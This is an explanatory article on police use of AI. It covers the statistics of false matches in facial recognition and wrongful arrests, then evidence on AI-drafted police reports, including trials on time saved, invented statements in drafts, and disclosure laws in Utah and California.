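A large database makes a strong resemblance less informative than it seems. Suppose that only one stranger in a million looks enough like the suspect to convince an operator. A database of 19 million people then contains about 19 such strangers. Even if the offender is also in the database, someone picked from these 20 people on looks alone has a 5 percent chance of being the offender. Identifying the offender therefore requires other evidence, such as where the person was at the time.

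In November 2026 HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police in England and Wales, found that officers sometimes did not carry out these checks thoroughly enough and placed "excessive reliance on potential matches" (quoted by CaraComp). It also found that police did not always record their use of the technology, and that forces kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

The missing records make it less reassuring that, up to November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. If an officer does not record that a match led to a suspect, nobody can later trace a wrongful arrest to the software. The number of innocent people police have questioned because of a false match is also unknown.

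In one of the best-documented wrongful arrests, Detroit police detained Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. A facial recognition search using a poor-quality picture from the shop's security video had returned his old driving-licence photograph. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, police then showed a set of photographs, including his, to a security contractor, who picked Williams despite having seen only the same video and not the theft itself.

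The line-up mostly repeated the evidence from the face match. The software had chosen Williams because his photograph resembled the man in the video, and the contractor compared the same photograph with the same man. An alibi, a fingerprint or the location of his phone could have contradicted the match, but comparing him with the video again was likely to repeat the mistake. Prosecutors dropped the case. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to stop arresting people based solely on a face match or on a photographic line-up that directly follows one.

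That rule addresses automation bias better than a reminder to be careful, such as the one British police gave after the NPL test by reissuing their existing training and guidance. An officer who trusts a match too much will often believe the checks have been adequate, but a requirement for independent evidence applies however confident the officer is.

### Who decides how many mistakes are acceptable?

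In Britain, police have largely set their own error rate. The chiefs' council raised the threshold for the national database and later lowered it again, and forces choose the settings for their live cameras. Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The force made that decision itself, before the regulator's audit. The ICO has since urged police to follow its recommendations on data governance (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

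Courts can intervene, though slowly. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not properly considered whether it might discriminate. NEC had refused to disclose details of its software, so the force could not fully assess it. NPL's later test showed that a laboratory can count a network's mistakes on known faces without knowing how the network works.

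The government now plans to move some of these decisions away from the police. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces new safeguards and an independent watchdog. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked who will judge whether each use of the technology works and is acceptable. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) also leaves open whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. A watchdog that could inspect records but not set the threshold might not have prevented the 2024 reversal, though it could have documented it.

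A fixed algorithm makes this kind of oversight feasible. NPL's results hold for every search with the version it tested, as long as the pictures, database and threshold are similar. Police can also reduce false matches in all forces at once by changing the threshold. If the software learned from each search, NPL would have to keep retesting it, especially if it learned from matches that officers had wrongly accepted.

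But a fixed algorithm's errors also persist until someone acts. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men, and different results across racial groups. Police chiefs received NPL's more detailed figures two years later, and the public saw them 15 months after that. During that time the correction was known and available, but it was in use for only about a month.

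## What happens when police rely on AI that writes?

Software that writes police reports has no equivalent of the match threshold in face recognition, which police can raise if they get too many false matches. Its mistakes also take the form of ordinary sentences. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, reported on 1 December that hundreds of US police departments use Draft One, a product of the body-camera maker Axon. Nearly all US convictions come from guilty pleas, so lawyers often settle a case based on the police report, without a trial to test it.

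### From a recording to a draft

Draft One uses speech recognition to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into text. The officer enters the type of crime, how serious it was and whether police made an arrest. The software then sends the transcript and these details to a language model, along with Axon's instructions for writing a report. In 2024 the model was GPT-4, according to *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024). The draft covers the background, what the officer and the suspect did, and the grounds for suspicion.

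The model receives no images, so if a man nods or silently hides a knife, the draft leaves it out unless somebody mentions it. Draft One leaves gaps in the text for such observations, and some officers have learned to describe aloud what they see. Their descriptions make the draft more complete, but a sentence based on them is not independent evidence that the officer was right.

Officers have to correct the draft, fill in the gaps and sign a statement that the report matches what they remember. Axon says the software can also insert deliberate errors for officers to remove and require them to write a minimum amount themselves. A bug let officers get around these safeguards at least three times, according to a July 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

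EFF also found that Draft One did not keep a draft after the officer had copied the text into the department's records system and closed the window, so nobody could tell later which sentences the model had written. Techdirt, which reprinted the findings, quotes an Axon product manager as saying that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

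### Does it save time?

Axon advertised Draft One with a police department's statement that the software had cut report-writing time by 82 percent. Adams and colleagues tested it in 2024 in Manchester, New Hampshire, where a report took 55 minutes on average. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then compared the time from opening a report to submitting it. Across 755 reports, the software made no significant difference. A wider comparison of 6,084 reports over a year gave the same result.

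The trial would almost certainly have detected an 82 percent, or 45-minute, reduction in writing time. It could have missed a five-minute reduction, because writing times vary widely and the researchers had planned for a sample large enough to detect a ten-minute difference.

The 82 percent came from officers' own estimates in Fort Collins, Colorado, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* KQED reports that officers in the same department took eight minutes per report with Draft One and 23 without, a saving of 65 percent. Officers who can choose when to use the software may use it for short, simple reports. Randomly assigning officers to use it or not keeps that choice from distorting the result.

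Officers' impressions are also a poor guide to whether the software saves time. In Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Ian Adams, who led the Manchester trial, says that about half the officers who used Draft One believed it saved them time. Manchester stopped using it in 2024. So did the police in Anchorage, Alaska, after a three-month trial in which the time officers spent reviewing drafts offset the time they saved writing.

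Hertfordshire police in Britain had a similar experience with ADA, a program that drafts witness statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. ADA produced a first draft in two or three minutes, but Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) found in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* that extra quality checks cancelled out some of the gains. Adams puts the net effect at 18.5 more minutes per incident. An officer who skips the checks will save time, so a department that measures a large saving should find out whether its officers still read the drafts carefully.

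### How many errors reach the final report?

Nobody knows how often an approved AI-drafted report contains a false statement. To find out, researchers would have to compare a large sample of reports with the recordings, sentence by sentence, and do the same for reports that officers wrote unaided.

The best available evidence is a blind experiment by Adams and others. In it, 92 police supervisors with an average of 22 years' experience of approving reports rated 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The supervisors could not tell which reports involved AI. They rated the two kinds similarly for overall quality but rated the AI-assisted ones lower on accuracy. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes the technology, quotes Adams as saying the difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

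This finding is a warning, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because the supervisors had not been at the scene and could rate only how accurate a report seemed. They rated six qualities, and if the ratings were independent and AI affected none of them, there would still be a 21 percent chance of a difference this significant in at least one. Newer language models may also make fewer mistakes than the one behind these reports. Axon's own study, in which 24 experts rated 120 narratives without knowing which ones Draft One had helped to write, also tested how the text read.

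The experiment is more informative about supervisors as a safeguard. They judged the AI-assisted reports less accurate but did not reject more of them, approving about 22 percent of the reports in each group.

In Hertfordshire, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found small errors and omissions in the AI-drafted statements, including some details the program had invented. The statements also used words that witnesses normally would not, although a statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words. The program helped officers who found writing difficult, but experienced officers wrote better statements without it. The evaluation covered only the first version, which the developers have since completely revised.

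Even a low error rate adds up over a long report. Suppose a draft contains 40 factual statements, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of being wrong. The table shows how many reports would still contain an error after the officer's review.

| Share of errors the officer catches | Approved reports with at least one error |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 95% | 1% |

The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida produced more than 3,000 reports with Draft One in about four months. If 1 percent of them contained an error, about 30 reports would be affected, and at 10 percent about 300 would be. Axon's deliberate errors could help a department estimate its own error rate, because they show how many mistakes its officers miss. But the estimate would be too low if the deliberate errors were easier to spot than real ones.

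### The frog and the threat

In Heber City, Utah, a police body camera recorded a call while Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. The AI software mixed the film into its draft report, which said the officer had turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel told FOX 13 in January 2026 that this was when the department "learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports". The department was testing Draft One and a rival product, Code Four. *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog post by SmarterArticles, attributes the error to Draft One.

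Any reader would catch that mistake, but in October 2026 ABC News reported a far more dangerous one from Australia. Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats against" a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that". Police found the error because they were testing the software on an old case and compared the draft with the recording.

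The errors about the frog and the threat may have similar causes. The software has only a stream of words from which to infer who is speaking, whether the words are part of the incident and whether a phrase is a denial. Poor sound makes this harder. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) tested another speech-recognition program on body-camera recordings and found that it did well on routine traffic stops but repeated phrases or missed important details in chaotic scenes. The City of Boulder, Colorado, whose police use Draft One, lists chaotic incidents, serious crimes and long interviews among the situations where drafts can be worse. A department that tests the software on minor incidents will therefore tend to overestimate how well it handles major ones.

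### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police in England used a general-purpose AI assistant and had no recording to check its output against. In October 2025 the force advised Birmingham's safety advisory group on whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa the following month. The group decided to exclude them. The police report supporting the ban cited a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that had never taken place.

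In early January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI and that an officer had found the match through a Google search. He corrected this in a letter to the committee the following week, saying that the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot and that he had only just learned of it. He apologised, and stepped down later that month after the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him. By August the police watchdog was investigating him for possible gross misconduct, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated for 'gross misconduct'* (2026).

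The police inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the force's case besides the match that AI invented, and concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. The invented match fitted this view, so it was less likely to make anyone suspicious, although checking West Ham's past results would have exposed it. The force also tracked the sources of its information so poorly that its chief gave Parliament the wrong explanation.

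### Why a threshold cannot fix this

The sentences in a drafted report do not have scores, as face matches do. Departments can adjust Draft One, for example by requiring more editing, but no setting lets them reduce invented threats by accepting more omissions of real ones. Turning down the model's randomness would not help much, because the model could then make the same mistake every time.

Fluent writing also hides signs of possible errors. A hurried officer's report often has gaps and clumsy sentences, which help a supervisor see where to ask questions. A language model writes equally smooth sentences whether it got the words right or wrong. SmarterArticles gives the example of whether a suspect reached "toward" his waistband or "into" it, which could decide whether a shooting seems justified. Automation bias makes such an error still harder to catch, because the reviewer starts from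 a text that already looks finished.

The vendor can also replace the language model, or its supplier can update it. The department's earlier tests may then not apply to the software its officers use, and even a better model can introduce negative flips, which are errors on cases the old model got right. A department could keep a few hundred old recordings with an agreed list of facts for each, and run them through the software after every update. Few departments could do this without the vendor's help, since they may not know that the model has changed.

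Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, adds that vendors may have an interest in what the reports say. Axon also makes Tasers, so a report that blames a Taser for an injury could harm its business. Stanley bases this argument on incentives, not on evidence that a company has slanted its reports. But if drafts disappear, outsiders would find a slant very hard to detect.

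### What officers forget

Reports written without AI have errors too. Officers often write them from memory, hours after the event, under pressure from staff shortages and waiting calls. The US Justice Department's COPS Office reports that users value the software because it captures everything people said, including words the officer did not notice or does not remember. Boulder's officers say that even a draft that is not very good can remind them of details and give them a starting point.

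This is a strong argument for giving officers a transcript, but a weaker one for letting a model write the first account. An officer who reads the draft first may later remember the draft's version of events. The ACLU believes this contamination of memory can't be solved even in theory. Adams suggests a compromise in which officers first write notes or dictate what happened in their own words, the model turns this into a report, and the officers then edit every sentence. This would preserve their first account for comparison with the recording, but reading the model's version could still influence their later testimony.

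Writing also helps people remember. A serious case may take a year to reach trial, and by then an officer who only reviewed a report will probably recall less of the event than one who wrote it. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief who took part in the same discussion, fears that an officer will tell a court, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it."

### Disclosure laws and first drafts

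Since May 2025, Utah has required police officers to disclose when generative AI helped write a report and to certify that they have checked the report. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring departments to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, and to record who used the software and which recordings it drew on. As EFF described it in 2025, Draft One could not comply with the California law because it did not keep its drafts.

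Elsewhere, much depends on prosecutors and police departments. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any police narrative written with AI's help. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported in November that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, had emailed police agencies about disclosing AI in written narratives. In June 2026, police in England and Wales paused the use of AI in court statements because of concerns about accuracy, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026).

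Disclosure rules are easy to get around. The law professor Andrew Ferguson writes in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that police in Lafayette, Indiana, and in Fort Collins deliberately turned off Draft One's default transparency settings. Some police chiefs did not know which of their departments' reports AI had drafted, because officers had pasted the AI's text into reports they presented as their own. Some officers also use public chatbots, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, and a department's report-writing software does not record this use.

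A defence lawyer can learn from a disclosure that AI was involved, but not which sentences to question. California's rule is more useful because the lawyer can compare the first draft with the final report and see what the officer changed. Researchers who also had the recording could count the errors in the drafts, the ones officers corrected and the new ones officers introduced.
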